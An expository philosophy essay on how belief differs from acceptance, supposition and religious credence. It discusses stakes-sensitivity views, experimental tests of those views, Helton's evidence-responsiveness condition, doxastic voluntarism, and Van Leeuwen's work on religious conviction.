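*A Permissivist Alternative to Encroachment*, by Quanbeck and Worsnip (2025), also gives practical factors a role in setting a threshold for belief, though not quite the same role as they have on the moving-threshold view. Permissivists hold that the same evidence can allow more than one attitude. A permissivist could say that the climber may either believe the ladder is sound or leave the question open, and that the danger of a fall is a reason to leave it open. The harm from a mistake need not be physical. In a case that Quanbeck and Worsnip quote, someone struggling to stay off alcohol comes home from a reception, proud that he didn't drink. A speaker there spilled wine on his sleeve, and his spouse smells it and thinks he has been drinking.

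### A disposition that high stakes can override

Ross and Schroeder want to explain Sarah's case without making belief depend on a threshold. They start from the fact that nobody can consider every possibility. In their example, Renzo has to return a DVD within twenty minutes. The Canal St. Express costs $3 and is certain to get him there on time. The Broadway train costs $2 but has a 50% chance of skipping his stop, in which case he would also pay a $5 fine. He compares a certain cost of $3 with an average cost of $4.50 and takes the express. He ignores the chance that the fares have gone up or that somebody will rob him on the train. If he considered every such possibility, he would not decide before the shop closed.

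Renzo also cannot consider, for each possibility, whether to ignore it. He would have to ignore other possibilities while doing so, and would then have to ask whether he should have ignored those. Ross and Schroeder conclude that people must have automatic dispositions to treat some uncertain propositions as true. If nothing could override these dispositions, Sarah would give her nephew the sandwich on the right. So the dispositions must be defeasible, meaning that they can give way, for example when a mistake would obviously have bad consequences. Ross and Schroeder propose that to believe something is, at least in part, to have such a disposition.

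On this account, Bratman can believe that the ladder is sound while he inspects it. He is still disposed to treat it as sound, but the thought of falling two storeys overrides that disposition. If an argument with his daughter took his mind off the height, he might climb without checking the ladder. That would be careless but easy to understand, because he would be relying on something he already believed. If the belief had disappeared as soon as he needed to climb, it would be less clear why he skipped the check.

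Ross and Schroeder argue that the moving threshold gives a different result, even though anyone whose credence is high enough will act as if the proposition were true. In their example, a more careful Renzo remembers that the scanner rejects one ticket in 10,000, so he might have to buy a second one. He works out expected costs of $3.0003 for the express and $4.5002 for the Broadway train, and takes the express. He would do the same if he simply assumed that the scanner would accept his ticket, but he has instead included the chance of a rejection in his calculation. According to Ross and Schroeder, someone could do this every time and never be disposed to treat the ticket as valid, yet on the threshold view that person would still believe it was valid.

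They also imagine Quirin, who treats propositions as true when his credence in them is between 0.99 and 0.999999, but starts calculating again when it is higher. No theory that equates belief with high enough credence can say both that Quirin believes what he treats as true and that treating a proposition as true is essential to believing it. Few people are like Quirin, but the argument requires only that he be possible.

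Another objection, from Ross and Schroeder, is that an outright belief can be wrong in a way that a credence cannot. Suppose a man has a credence of 0.999 that the ladder is sound, and it breaks. He can truthfully say that he only claimed it was very likely to be sound. If he had believed outright that it was sound, he would have been wrong. Ross and Schroeder conclude that no credence, however high, can be the same thing as an outright belief. Weatherson accepts this criticism of his earlier account. He now thinks that a false belief is a mistake because it leads a person to rule out the situation she is actually in.

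Ross and Schroeder allow that something changes when the stakes rise. They distinguish having a belief from occurrently believing, which means actively holding the proposition in mind as true. To explain why Sarah lacks knowledge, they suppose it would be irrational for her to treat the sandwich as almond butter in this situation, so she would not be justified in occurrently believing that it is. She may still rationally keep the background belief. This brings them fairly close to Weatherson, who thinks Erwin loses his belief about Agincourt when he considers the bet but could regain it once he turned to something else. Ross and Schroeder still disagree with Weatherson about whether the lasting disposition is enough for belief.

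### What is left for acceptance

If Ross and Schroeder are right, Bratman's example of the chair and the ladder does not show that people need acceptance as well as belief. In the example, Bratman believes that both are sound. He relies on his belief about the chair, but the danger of a fall keeps him from relying on his belief about the ladder. Paglieri could reach the same conclusion using only the belief that the ladder might break and the wish not to fall.

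But a disposition to use what one believes, even if it can be overridden, cannot explain why people reason from things they do not believe. The builder has no automatic tendency to treat 58,000 as the total cost. He chose that figure as a precaution, so the stakes led him to adopt a new premise, whereas in the ladder example they are a reason to stop relying on one.

People can also set a belief aside when they aren't worried about being wrong. A juror disregards an inadmissible confession because the judge has told her to, and she should do so even if she is sure that relying on it would lead to the right verdict. Ross and Schroeder could add orders and duties to the things that override the disposition to rely on a belief. But they would then have to explain how she keeps following the order through a week of evidence, and that explanation would probably need something like acceptance.

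On Keith Frankish's view, someone has an outright belief if she is highly confident that she has adopted a policy of using the proposition as a premise, and attaches great value to keeping to that policy. Ross and Schroeder object that she could then rationally be certain that a proposition was false and believe it at the same time. The instructor who treats every gun as loaded comes close to this, since she would be very unwilling to give up her policy even for a gun she has just emptied.

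Stakes sensitivity is therefore good evidence about what a person takes for granted but poor evidence about what she believes. If she stops relying on a claim when a mistake would be more serious, she may have lost the belief, kept it but stopped using it, or only ever accepted the claim. If she keeps relying on it, she may be like Stubbie, or she may have accepted it under a rule that makes no exceptions, as the instructor has.

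### What experiments on stakes have measured

Philosophers disagree about these cases partly because they disagree about what it is natural to say about Sarah. Experimenters have therefore presented similar stories to non-philosophers, but have mostly asked about knowledge.

Ángel Pinillos asked people how many times a student would have to proofread an essay before he knew it had no typos. They gave higher numbers when the student had more to lose from a typo. But the question does not hold the student's evidence fixed, because each reading gives him more of it, so the result is weaker evidence that knowledge depends on stakes than it seems.

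A version of the ladder rule shows why this matters. Suppose there is an even chance that the essay contains one typo, each reading has an 80 per cent chance of catching it, and the student loses 1 unit of value for each reading. If he would lose 4 units by missing the typo, he should stop after one clean reading, because another would be worth only about 0.5 to him. If he would lose 400, he should read the essay up to four times, since even after three clean readings a fourth is worth about 2.5. So people who give a higher number for the second student may just be saying how much checking is worthwhile for him. The phrase "has to" encourages this, since it can mean either that he ought to read the essay again or that he needs to in order to know.

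Wesley Buckwalter and Jonathan Schaffer replaced the verb in Pinillos's question with "believes" and with "hopes", and found a similar pattern for both. But a student can hope that his essay has no typos before he has read it once, however much depends on it. If higher stakes raise the number of readings people give even for "hopes", their answers probably reflect something other than the threshold for knowledge or belief. The result for "believes" may therefore not show that the threshold moves with the stakes.

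In *Nothing at Stake in Knowledge*, David Rose and colleagues tested people in several cultures on the more usual kind of story, in which the evidence stays the same and only the cost of error differs. They found that the stakes did not affect whether people said the character knew. This test is fairer than the typo question, and its result weakens the case for a moving threshold, which relies heavily on the intuition that Sarah knows in one case and not in the other.

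But neither result is direct evidence of what happens to belief. One participant may deny that Sarah knows because Sarah's evidence seems too weak for such a decision, while assuming that Sarah believes what Hannah told her. Another may say that Sarah knows without having considered whether Sarah has become less sure. The participants are also judging a character in a story and have nothing to lose themselves, so their answers show how people describe someone under pressure, but may not show how pressure would affect their own beliefs.

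### Nagel's explanation

Jennifer Nagel suggests that high stakes affect belief through ordinary psychology. When a mistake would be serious, people tend to look for more evidence before they make up their minds, and they feel less sure until they have it. If so, the two Sarahs may not have the same credence. With her nephew in the kitchen, Sarah may start to wonder whether Hannah mixed up left and right, and readers may imagine her as hesitant even though the story doesn't say she is. Their reason for denying that she knows would then be the familiar one that she is not confident enough.

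The same could happen at the foot of the ladder. Suppose Bratman looks up and his credence that the ladder is sound drops from 0.999 to 0.99. The expected loss from climbing at once rises from 5 to 50, so he has even more reason to inspect. If he also stops believing outright that the ladder is sound, his lower confidence could explain the change without any shift in the threshold for belief. Weatherson, citing Nagel, describes the case in which the prize shocks Stubbie into reconsidering. In Weatherson's terms, the stakes have caused the change of belief without being part of what belief is.

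Nagel's explanation works better for some people than for others. Someone who rarely climbs ladders may well lose confidence when he looks up at one, but a roofer who has checked his ladder every morning for twenty years probably doesn't. If an apprentice asks him whether it is sound, he may say "Of course" while still checking the rungs. He checks them because a fall could injure him, and his confidence may not have changed at all.

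### A test that would separate the explanations

To find out whether stakes affect belief, an experimenter would have to measure people's confidence, their outright belief and their actions separately. Suppose she gives everyone the same short report on a ladder, covering its age, its make and the result of its last inspection. She tells half of them that they will use it to reach a low shelf and the other half that they will use it to reach a roof. Compared with the low shelf, the roof should have these effects:

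| Explanation | Confidence | Outright belief that the ladder is sound | Willingness to pay for an inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threshold for belief rises | Same | Less common | Higher |
| The belief remains, but people stop relying on it | Same | Equally common | Higher |
| The stakes make people less sure | Lower | Less common | Higher |

All three explanations predict the same action, so a study that recorded only who paid for an inspection could not show which one is correct. The same problem would arise in a study that recorded only that an animal fled more readily when it had less to lose by fleeing.

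The experimenter's question about confidence has to detect small differences, because these can matter a great deal when the stakes are high. Most people could not say whether their credence was 0.999 or 0.998, but they might do better if she asked how many of 10,000 ladders with the same report would break. Even then, if confidence appeared not to change, she would have to show that her question could have detected a drop large enough to explain the change in belief.

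Outright belief is harder to measure. A participant might believe the ladder is sound but not say so to someone about to climb it, because saying so is itself risky. The experimenter could ask for private answers that nobody will act on, and mix the question in with others about the same report. She could also ask participants later whether they would be surprised to learn that the ladder was cracked. It would be better to ask different people about confidence and belief, since anyone who has just said that ten ladders in 10,000 would break may be reluctant to say outright that this one is sound.

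To keep the evidence fixed, the experimenter should collect these answers before anyone can inspect the ladder or read more about it. She also has to make sure that the task itself gives no evidence about the ladder. People might reasonably suppose that a ladder reserved for roofs is sturdier, or suspect that an experimenter who offers inspections knows of a fault. She could prevent both problems by showing everyone the same ladder, offering everyone the same inspection, and letting them see her toss a coin to decide who would go up to the roof.

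Suppose the participants who drew the roof were less likely to believe that the ladder was sound, but no less confident that it was. The experimenter could then tell them that they would be using the ladder to reach the shelf after all. On Weatherson's account of ordinary people, their belief should return at once, without any feeling of relief. If the danger had instead made them rethink the report, some should still doubt the ladder when they reached for the shelf.

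## Evidence, practical reasons and choice

In the ladder experiment, everyone reads the same report and only the danger differs. In a test of evidence responsiveness, everyone faces the same climb, but the experimenter gives some people a second report that mentions a crack. Anyone in that group who believed the ladder was sound should stop believing it.

That "should" could be a prediction about what people usually do, a claim about what they are able to do, or a standard that they may fail to meet. Helton (2020) distinguishes these readings in *If You Can't Change What You Believe, You Don't Believe It*. A stubborn climber may not be inclined to give up his belief, even though he is able to and ought to.

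### Regulation for truth

People often change their beliefs to fit the evidence. Someone who expects coffee in the pot and sees that it is empty stops believing there is any. But Helton cites research suggesting that people tend to keep their beliefs when they get evidence against them, and that they may start by believing almost any claim they consider. If a state had to follow the evidence closely to count as a belief, people might have very few beliefs.

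Shah and Velleman (2005), in *Doxastic Deliberation*, make a weaker claim about what people do and add a standard for belief. They use "acceptance" for any attitude of regarding something as true, so belief, assumption and imagination are all kinds of acceptance. Belief differs from the other kinds partly in its "regulation for truth": beliefs tend to form, grow stronger and disappear in response to evidence. This need not be intentional, since many beliefs simply come from looking and listening. People adopt an assumption, by contrast, because it helps an inquiry or an argument, and drop it when it stops helping.

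Shah and Velleman use a feature they call transparency to argue for the standard that a belief is correct if and only if it is true. Suppose a president says that Iraq is hiding weapons of mass destruction, and a listener asks herself whether to believe him. She can answer only by considering whether Iraq has the weapons. Assuming is different because, even if she knows that Iraq has none, she may still have to decide whether to assume that it does for the sake of argument.

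Regulation for truth cannot explain transparency by itself. If beliefs only tend to follow the evidence, wishful thinking can influence them, but then it is unclear why the listener may not also consider whether the belief would be pleasant. If beliefs had to follow the evidence strictly, she would have to ignore whether the belief would be pleasant, but wishful beliefs would be impossible. Shah and Velleman conclude that the tendency is weak and that people apply the standard of truth whenever they ask themselves what to believe, so wishful thinking can still influence them when they aren't asking.

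A critic could say that the listener considers only the truth because she is trying to find it out. *Transparency belongs to action, not to belief* similarly treats transparency as a feature of deliberating, which is something people do. Either explanation leaves a contrast with acceptance in Bratman's sense, because the lawyer can decide whether to take her client's innocence for granted without settling whether he is innocent.

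### Beliefs that nobody could revise

Helton's own view is that a state is a belief only if the person who has it is able to revise it in response to strong evidence against it that nothing else she knows undermines. She must be able to do this with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has. Helton argues that a person who has such evidence against a belief is rationally obliged to revise it, and that nobody can be obliged to revise a state she is unable to revise.

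The ability need not be under her control. Helton compares it to falling asleep or recognising a loved one's voice, which people can do, but not at will. This also helps with a puzzle Aikin describes in *Belief, Control, and Evidence*. People ask each other "How could you believe that?" even though nobody can directly control whether she believes that water is wet. On Helton's account, the criticism is fair if the person could have responded to the evidence, even if she could not have chosen to.

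Many irrational beliefs pass this test. Helton cites an experiment in which Schwind and colleagues asked people whether they approved of using medicines to improve mental, artistic or athletic abilities. The participants then chose one of eight arguments to read, four on each side. They tended to pick one they already agreed with, and their views hardly changed. Participants who were encouraged to read an opposing argument moderated their views, so they had been able to revise them all along.

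In one example of an opinion that fails the test, a woman learns from good evidence that her local market is on Fridays. A small brain lesion then leaves her unable to revise this one opinion. When the market moves to Sundays, she sees the flyers, her friends tell her, and she even comes across the market one Sunday, but she keeps turning up to shop every Friday. Helton denies that she still believes the market is on Fridays.

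This is hard to accept, because on the day of the lesion she would have said and done exactly what she did the day before. Michael Bishop, commenting on Helton's paper, imagines a second woman with the same lesion who happens never to meet evidence against her opinion. It would be odd if only the second woman had the belief. Helton answers that neither has it, because neither would change her mind if she met such evidence, just as a glass can be breakable even if nobody ever strikes it.

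Neil Van Leeuwen agrees that states like this are not beliefs but objects to Helton's argument. Suppose a dog's owners say she ought to come when they call. If "ought" implies "can", it follows that she can come, but it would be better to find out whether she can hear. Helton replies that she has also looked at the psychological evidence, and that she would give up her view if it turned out that people could revise few or none of their opinions.

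Delusions are a harder case than the market. A man may insist that an impostor has replaced his wife, whatever his family and doctors show him. Helton lists Tim Bayne, Elisabeth Pacherie and Lisa Bortolotti among the philosophers who accept something like the view that some beliefs cannot respond to evidence. On Helton's own view, the man may still be able to respond to evidence even if fear or another strong emotion stops him from doing so, just as a glass wrapped in padding is still fragile. If he would change his mind once the fear had passed, his delusion may be a belief.

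Helton treats stubborn loyalty in the same way. In a case from Sharon Ryan, the police show a woman conclusive proof that her friend stole her most prized possession, but she cannot bring herself to give up her belief in the friend's innocence. Helton would deny that this is a belief only if the woman would still hold it after losing all affection for the friend and considering the proof for years. Helton's test is therefore lenient, but an observer could seldom tell whether someone had failed it.

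Even a clear failure would not make the state an acceptance in Bratman's sense. Helton suggests that the woman's opinion about the market might be an assumption or a pretence. But people can normally drop assumptions and pretences when they have no more use for them, and the woman cannot drop her opinion.

### What a reward can change

Suppose someone offers a woman a million dollars to believe that the world is flat. The blog post *Inquiry and Deliberation* (2005) observes that the money has no weight when she deliberates about what to believe. Money can influence acceptance more directly. Suppose a bank offers Bratman's builder 500 to plan for a total of 60,000 instead of 58,000. He can switch to the new figure at once, and switch back if the bank withdraws the offer. If the bank offered him 500 to believe that the work will cost 60,000, he could say that he did, but he would still expect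 to pay about 48,000.

Shah and Velleman explain the difference by what it takes to make a judgement. A person can tell herself that something is so for any reason, as when she makes up a story or adopts a hypothesis, but she makes a judgement only if she is trying to get the answer right. If she affirms something only for money, she isn't making a judgement.

A reward can still produce a belief indirectly. The builder might spend a month listening only to friends whose renovations went over budget, and end up expecting a bill of 60,000. But this would take time, might not work, and would depend on what he took to be evidence. The offer itself can also be evidence, if he suspects that the bank knows something about prices. An experimenter should therefore explain why she is offering the money, and check soon afterwards what the person expects, using a private bet that doesn't affect the reward.

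### Deciding to believe

Some philosophers think people can sometimes decide to believe. *A New Rejection of Doxastic Voluntarism* (Rosell 2009) discusses examples by Carl Ginet. In one, a man is fifty miles from home when his wife asks whether he locked the door. He seems to remember doing so, but not clearly. Turning back would be a great nuisance and he doesn't want to worry for the rest of the trip, so he decides to drive on and, according to Ginet, to believe that he locked it. Ginet says the man both stakes something on the door being locked and dismisses the possibility that it isn't. A gambler who bets on heads also stakes something, but he may still think about what he will do if the coin lands tails.

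Rosell replies that the man has only accepted that the door is locked. The man has good practical reasons to accept this, but his memory is no clearer than before. An opponent can object that Rosell invokes acceptance only to explain away the counterexample. If believing something is just being disposed to act as if it were true, the man believes that he locked the door. Rosell grants that the distinction between belief and acceptance cannot settle the matter alone, and supports it with an argument from Bernard Williams. Williams argued that if a person could knowingly acquire a belief whether or not it was true, it is unclear how she could think of it as a belief, since beliefs are supposed to represent reality.

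Rosell also remarks that people who merely accept something have as much reason as before to look for more evidence, while believers stop looking. This suggests that a neighbour could test whether the driver believes he locked the door or merely accepts it, by ringing him and offering to try the handle. If the driver is grateful, he had probably only put the question out of his mind. If he says there is no need because he locked it, he may have come to believe it, though perhaps only because he kept telling himself so during the drive.

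In *Belief as Commitment to the Truth*, Singh argues that belief is voluntary in a different sense. On Singh's account, to believe something is to represent it as true and to commit oneself to the standard that this representation is correct if and only if it is true. Sincere assertion is similar, since people assert things voluntarily but cannot sincerely assert what they think is false. So belief can involve the will even though people cannot believe something in order to get a reward. If acceptance involves a commitment at all, its standard is practical, so a lawyer who accepts that her client is innocent has made no mistake in doing so if he turns out to be guilty.

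Others hold that practical considerations can be good reasons for belief, whether or not belief is voluntary. In *Reasons for Belief in Context*, Bradley (2023) reports that Susanna Rinard argues that all reasons for belief are practical. Bradley thinks that reasons can be practical or evidential, and that what a person ought to believe depends on which goal is in question. On this view, if a hopeful belief would improve someone's mood and help them get things done, they have a practical reason to hold it, even if they have no evidence for it.

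The incentive test can still separate belief from acceptance even if there are practical reasons for belief. A million dollars might make it worthwhile for someone to believe that the world is flat, and if a pill would produce the belief, it might be sensible to take it. But she could form the belief for the money only by taking the pill, whereas she could start using the claim that the world is flat as a premise without one.

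Bradley reports Selim Berker's observation that someone with equally strong practical reasons for two actions may do either, while someone with equally strong evidence for and against a claim should suspend judgement. Suppose a hiker has to reach a hut before dark and has no idea which of two paths leads there. She may take it for granted that the left one does, and plan her water and rests accordingly, but she should not believe it. Rosell argues mainly against the view that people can choose what to believe when the evidence is evenly balanced.

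### How evidence affects acceptance

Acceptance can respond to evidence. In his exchange with Helton, Bishop says that he has often gone to an Indian restaurant partly because he accepts that its food is delicious. When he hears from a reliable source that the food is now bad, he stops going. He suggests that acceptance must therefore respond to evidence too. Helton, who counts belief as a kind of acceptance, replies that Bishop's acceptance changed because it was also a belief.

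That may be true of the restaurant, but it does not fit the builder. He never believed that the bills would reach the old total, yet he would plan for more if the plumber raised his estimate. The higher estimate would change the builder's belief about how high the plumber's bill could go, and he would change his premise to match.

Other evidence should change what the builder believes without changing what he accepts. Suppose the carpenter tells him that most jobs like his have cost about 21,000, though a few have cost 30,000. The builder had expected to pay the carpenter 25,000, so his best guess for the whole project falls from 48,000 to 44,000. The top of the carpenter's range is still 30,000, so he keeps planning for a total of 58,000.

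The lawyer can similarly keep her premise when new evidence makes her more confident that her client is guilty. But she should give it up if she learns that the judge will not let her suggest another culprit and that her only hope is to challenge how the police obtained the records. This news makes the premise useless, even though it is not evidence about whether he took the money.

An experimenter who wants to separate belief from acceptance should therefore use evidence that bears on either the truth of a claim or the purpose of relying on it, but not both. If the evidence bears on both, as the plumber's new estimate does, the two attitudes may change together.

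### What friends owe each other

Sarah Stroud and Simon Keller hold that friendship can bear on what people should believe about their friends. If so, Mateo, the student whose best friend Shelby has probably cheated in an exam, might owe it to her to believe she is innocent. Soter doubts that people can choose to believe something for a moral reason when the evidence is against it. If they can't, such a duty is hard to explain. She suggests that many apparent duties of belief may be duties of acceptance, which people can fulfil by choice.

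A defender of Stroud and Keller could borrow Helton's weaker notion of ability. Affection often influences beliefs without anyone choosing it, so perhaps a good friend is someone whose beliefs it influences. But this would give Mateo no way to do his duty if he already believes that Shelby cheated. Acceptance would give him one, and it could eventually change his belief too. Soter points out that someone who accepts a claim for a long time is likely to look for different evidence. Mateo might ask Shelby about the ink on her arm and find out that she writes her shopping lists there.

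Some philosophers, including Rima Basu and Mark Schroeder, think that a belief can wrong someone even if it has no further effects. On this view, Mateo might wrong Shelby just by believing that she cheated, however well he treated her. Soter replies that a belief is very hard to suppress completely, so Shelby's complaint may be about the moments when it influences him. She adds that his belief mainly reflects the evidence he happens to have, while his effort to set it aside reflects what he values. She leaves open whether the belief could be wrong in itself.

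Whether Mateo's acceptance would satisfy Shelby depends partly on what she did. If she cheated, she may be touched that he stands by her despite what he thinks. If she is innocent, she probably wants him to see that she is. His acceptance would not give her this, because he could accept her innocence whatever he thought of the evidence.

But a belief he held out of loyalty would not give it to her either. If she learned that he would have believed her even after watching her copy the answers from her arm, she could no longer take his belief as a judgement of her character. She would want him to weigh the evidence as someone who knows her well. Mateo has seen much more of her than the teaching assistant has, and this may count in her favour, but what he has seen includes the last time she cheated and lied about it.

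## Using the tests together: the case of religious conviction

An observer who changes only the context, or only the evidence, often can't tell two attitudes apart. He learns more by running all the tests on one person, changing one thing at a time. Suppose Nora says that water from a saint's well cures illness. On the saint's day she drinks some for her bad knee and leaves her painkillers at home.

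The observer first changes the context by checking whether Nora also relies on the water on an ordinary Tuesday, when she has the same information and reminders. Next he returns to the saint's day but looks at a year when a mistake would do more harm, because her small daughter has a high fever. Then, with only the knee at stake again, he shows her records of 500 pilgrims who drank the water and recovered no faster than neighbours who stayed away. Finally he offers her 100 to go without painkillers for another week. Nora cannot unlearn the records, so he has to compare her response to the money with her attitude after reading them.

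At each step he should record what she expects as well as what she does.

The table shows how each attitude should respond. "Disputed" marks a prediction that some philosophers reject.

| Attitude | Different context | Higher cost of error | Evidence against the claim | Reward for using the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Stays the same (disputed) | Stays the same, though she may stop relying on it (disputed) | Weakens or ends (disputed) | No immediate change (disputed) |
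| Acceptance | Changes if her purpose does (disputed) | May change | Changes if the premise becomes less useful | Can start or stop at once |
| Supposition | Ends with the inquiry | No change, since she does not act on it | Can continue | Can start or stop at once |
| Pretence | Ends with the game or performance | Ends if acting on it becomes dangerous | Can continue | Can start or stop at once |
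| Fragmented belief | Changes with cues | As for belief (disputed) | As for belief, but another body of belief may keep the claim (disputed) | As for belief (disputed) |

Philosophers dispute every prediction about belief. Clarke lets belief vary with the possibilities a person takes seriously, and Weatherson lets it vary with the stakes. Helton requires only that the person be able to respond to the evidence, and some philosophers do not require even that. Ginet thinks people can sometimes decide to believe something for practical reasons. Cohen allows acceptance to hold across every context, and Paglieri thinks that only its effects change between contexts. But if a person adopts an attitude for money, keeps it despite contrary evidence and drops it when the context changes, it would be hard to call that attitude a belief on any of these views.

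### Faith that rests on acceptance

Philosophers and psychologists have argued over these tests most concretely in the case of religion. Alston thinks some committed Christians believe the doctrines of their church and others accept them. The believers regard the resurrection as a fact as plain as the existence of their friends. The accepters take seriously the possibility that the central doctrines are false, but have resolved to base their thinking, attitudes and behaviour on them.

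People can come to accept religious doctrines without believing them in several ways. One woman weighs the arguments and judges them good enough, although the doctrines never feel true to her. Another was certain as a child, lost her certainty, and stays because the church gives her life some structure. Alston says either woman may pray as faithfully as a believer and try as hard to live as Christ taught. But she will probably get less comfort from it than a believer does, and she may sometimes suspect that her dealings with God are all in her own mind.

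Alston denies that she is engaged in make-believe, because accepting a doctrine, in his sense, means accepting it as true. He distinguishes accepting from assuming with the example of a defensive captain in American football, who has to place his players before he knows what the other side will do. The captain may accept that the fullback will run straight at the middle of the line, or he may only assume it, placing his players accordingly without taking any view on whether it is true. By this standard, the lawyer only assumes that her client is innocent, so Alston's notion of acceptance is narrower than Bratman's.

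Alston's kind of acceptance is also harder to detect, because the accepter, like his philosopher of free will, uses her premises everywhere, at home and at work as well as in church. She differs from a believer mainly in having chosen them. Offering a reward might reveal that choice, but only within limits. The captain could not accept for any amount of money that the quarterback will run the wrong way, and a Christian likewise can accept only what already seems to her a serious possibility.

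Alston admits that he has no statistics on how many Christians are accepters and doubts that ordinary questionnaires could supply them. He relies instead on autobiographical essays by philosophers. William Wainwright writes that it is reasonable to embrace Christian theism even if it isn't more probable than not, which sounds like acceptance. Jeff Jordan prefers to call his faith a hope. But he also thinks Christianity is not very likely to be false, so he may believe it without much confidence.

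### Van Leeuwen's religious credence

In *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, Van Leeuwen (2014) proposes that many religious people have an attitude that is neither ordinary belief nor acceptance in Bratman's sense. He calls it "religious credence", though he does not mean a degree of belief between 0 and 1.

He contrasts it with factual belief, the attitude people usually have toward mundane truths, such as that dogs have noses. Factual beliefs guide people in every setting where they are relevant. In an experiment by Golomb and Kuersten, adults pretended with children that a piece of modelling dough was a cookie, then actually bit into it. The children were surprised, so they had remembered throughout the game that it was dough.

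Factual beliefs also fill in the background for other attitudes. Someone who imagines Michelangelo's David falling off a boat will imagine it sinking, because she believes that marble sinks, but she will not come to believe that the statue is at the bottom of the sea. Finally, contrary evidence tends to end a factual belief whether or not the person wants it to.

According to Van Leeuwen, religious credences generally lack these three features and have three others. People feel that they are acting well when they act on these credences, give them up when a special authority loses its standing, and elaborate on them freely. For example, Jonathan Edwards told his congregation in a 1741 sermon that God was angrier with many people still alive, doubtless including some of those present, than with many already in hell. Van Leeuwen says that nothing in the Bible implies this. By contrast, a man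 who believes there are almonds in his cupboard does not freely add cashews to what he believes is there.

Van Leeuwen presents his theory as a generalisation of Bratman's. He thinks that hypotheses, imaginings and religious credences adjust the background of belief as acceptance does, each in its own kind of setting. But Bratman's builder does not think himself a better man for planning on a total of 58,000, and he would drop the figure if the trades offered him fixed prices. He also knows that his attitude depends on the setting, whereas Van Leeuwen thinks that religious people are often unaware that theirs does. He thinks a shrine, a death in the family or a challenge to their identity can trigger the attitude without their deciding to adopt it.

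### Answers and actions that change with the setting

Some of his evidence comes from the Vezo of Madagascar. Astuti and Harris told some of them a story involving a religious ritual and asked whether a dead ancestor could still see or think. They gave others a naturalistic description of a corpse and asked the same questions. People who had heard the ritual story were more likely to say that the dead could still do these things. Harris and Giménez had already found this pattern among Spanish children.

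The results do not show which answer is the default. Bek and Lock found that people expressed less belief in an afterlife after a biological prompt, while an emotional prompt made no difference. Perhaps people believe in an afterlife all the time, and thinking about biology temporarily weakens the belief. Van Leeuwen replies that the emotional prompt was not a religious one, and that the effect of the biological prompt still shows that the belief depends somewhat on setting.

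Van Leeuwen, in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*, also describes a field experiment in which Duhaime had Muslim shopkeepers in Morocco choose between more and less generous gifts to charity. All those who chose while the call to prayer was audible took the most generous option, but fewer than half of those who chose in the 20 minutes after it did. Van Leeuwen cites other research suggesting that the thought of a punishing God motivates such generosity, and finds it puzzling that people would want to avoid punishment for only a few minutes.

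He also cites Edelman's finding that people in predominantly Christian American states look at less pornography than other Americans on Sundays, but more during the rest of the week. This evidence is weaker because it compares states rather than individuals, so the people who abstain on Sundays may not be the ones who look at more on other days.

### Conviction and contrary evidence

To illustrate resistance to evidence, Van Leeuwen compares two failed predictions. Many people expected computers to break down on 1 January 2000, and stopped expecting it when almost nothing happened. Members of doomsday cults have often kept their convictions after the predicted day passed, and some became more committed. The comparison is not quite fair, because some cult members had left their families over their prediction, while few people had done so over the computer problem. If only strong emotion kept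 the cult members from changing their minds, Helton could still count their convictions as beliefs.

Van Leeuwen also relies on Sauvayre's research on people who left cults. In 71 per cent of cases, a conflict of values set off the last stage of doubt, as when a member decided that the guru had behaved immorally. He concludes that the members had learned nothing that bore on whether the doctrines were true. But if a woman believes a doctrine because she trusts the guru's word, proof that he lies is evidence against it. Van Leeuwen himself describes an experiment in which young children relied less on new words from a toy lion or rhino that had earlier misnamed familiar objects, and he treats their reduced reliance as a sign of factual belief.

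Some religious convictions do give way to contrary evidence. In Papua New Guinea, a splinter group held elaborate rituals to bring back its ancestors and disbanded when they didn't come, though hunger may also have played a part. Van Leeuwen suggests that convictions open to such evidence tend to die out, which would explain why most surviving convictions resist it. Talmont-Kaminski (2016), in *Religious credence is not factual belief*, a commentary on Van Leeuwen's paper, points out that rituals often have practical aims, such as bringing rain, and that anyone can see whether it has rained. Nora's well is similar, because she can tell whether her knee has improved.

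### "Think" and "believe"

If religious credence is a separate attitude, people might have noticed it and describe it in different words. Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann (2021), in *To Believe Is Not to Think*, tested this in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu. In the first of three studies, 344 people completed 25 sentences by choosing "thinks" or "believes", or the nearest words in their own language. Ten sentences were religious, such as one about Jesus dying for human sins, and the rest were about matters of fact, such as Brazil being in South America. In every country, people chose "believes" more often for the religious sentences. The pattern was the same in the second study, where another 388 people could write any verb.

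The third study kept the final sentence fixed and changed only the story before it. In one pair of stories, a woman with headaches always refuses the aspirin her friends offer. Kerry refuses it because her medical school teaches that water is the cure, and Terry refuses it because her church teaches that prayer is. The 328 participants chose whether each woman "thinks" or "believes" that aspirin is not a cure. Participants again chose "believes" more often after the religious stories, but the effect's coefficient was 0.10, compared with 0.20 in the first study. If the two are comparable, the subject matter of the sentences may have accounted for much of the earlier difference. The effect was barely significant in Vanuatu and absent in rural Ghana. Van Leeuwen and colleagues suggest that people in rural Ghana may take a more matter-of-fact attitude to religious ideas.

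The participants did not use "believes" more for obscure facts than for famous ones, so they were not just marking uncertainty. In Ghana and Vanuatu, the most devoutly Christian samples, they used it even more for Christian doctrines than for those of another religion, so they were not just distancing themselves from a view they rejected.

But these are judgements about characters in stories, and Terry does not behave as Van Leeuwen's theory would predict. She refuses aspirin on ordinary afternoons, whenever her friends offer it, so her attitude would pass the context test for belief. Participants may have chosen "believes" because she got the idea from a church. To check this, researchers could write two more stories in which two women learn the same thing from the same church, but one acts on it all week and the other only on Sundays. If people use "believes" for the attitude Van Leeuwen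 describes, they should use it more for the woman who acts on the idea only on Sundays.

### Levy's reply and Van Leeuwen's answer

Levy denies that sensitivity to context depends on what a belief is about. He points to ordinary beliefs that come in and out of use, and to religious beliefs that often guide people well outside religious settings. According to Van Leeuwen, Levy thinks a belief stops guiding people when it is hard to call to mind or think with. For example, adults who studied mechanics at college fall back on untutored ideas when they predict how an object will move. A religious setting makes religious ideas easier to use, so people act on them there.

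Van Leeuwen answers that many of Levy's examples are not what he calls factual beliefs. In one, people would rather bet on a die showing an even number than on it showing 1, 4 or 6, although each bet wins on three of the six faces. Van Leeuwen calls this a preference, whereas a factual belief would be that a die has six sides. Another is the belief that a task was dull, which he thinks is partly an evaluation.

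He also denies that these religious ideas are hard to use. A physicist has no time to apply the formula d = ½gt² while trying to catch a falling ball, but anyone can understand on any day of the week that God is watching. If the idea came easily to the shopkeepers during the call to prayer, it was unlikely to be hard for them to use 20 minutes later.

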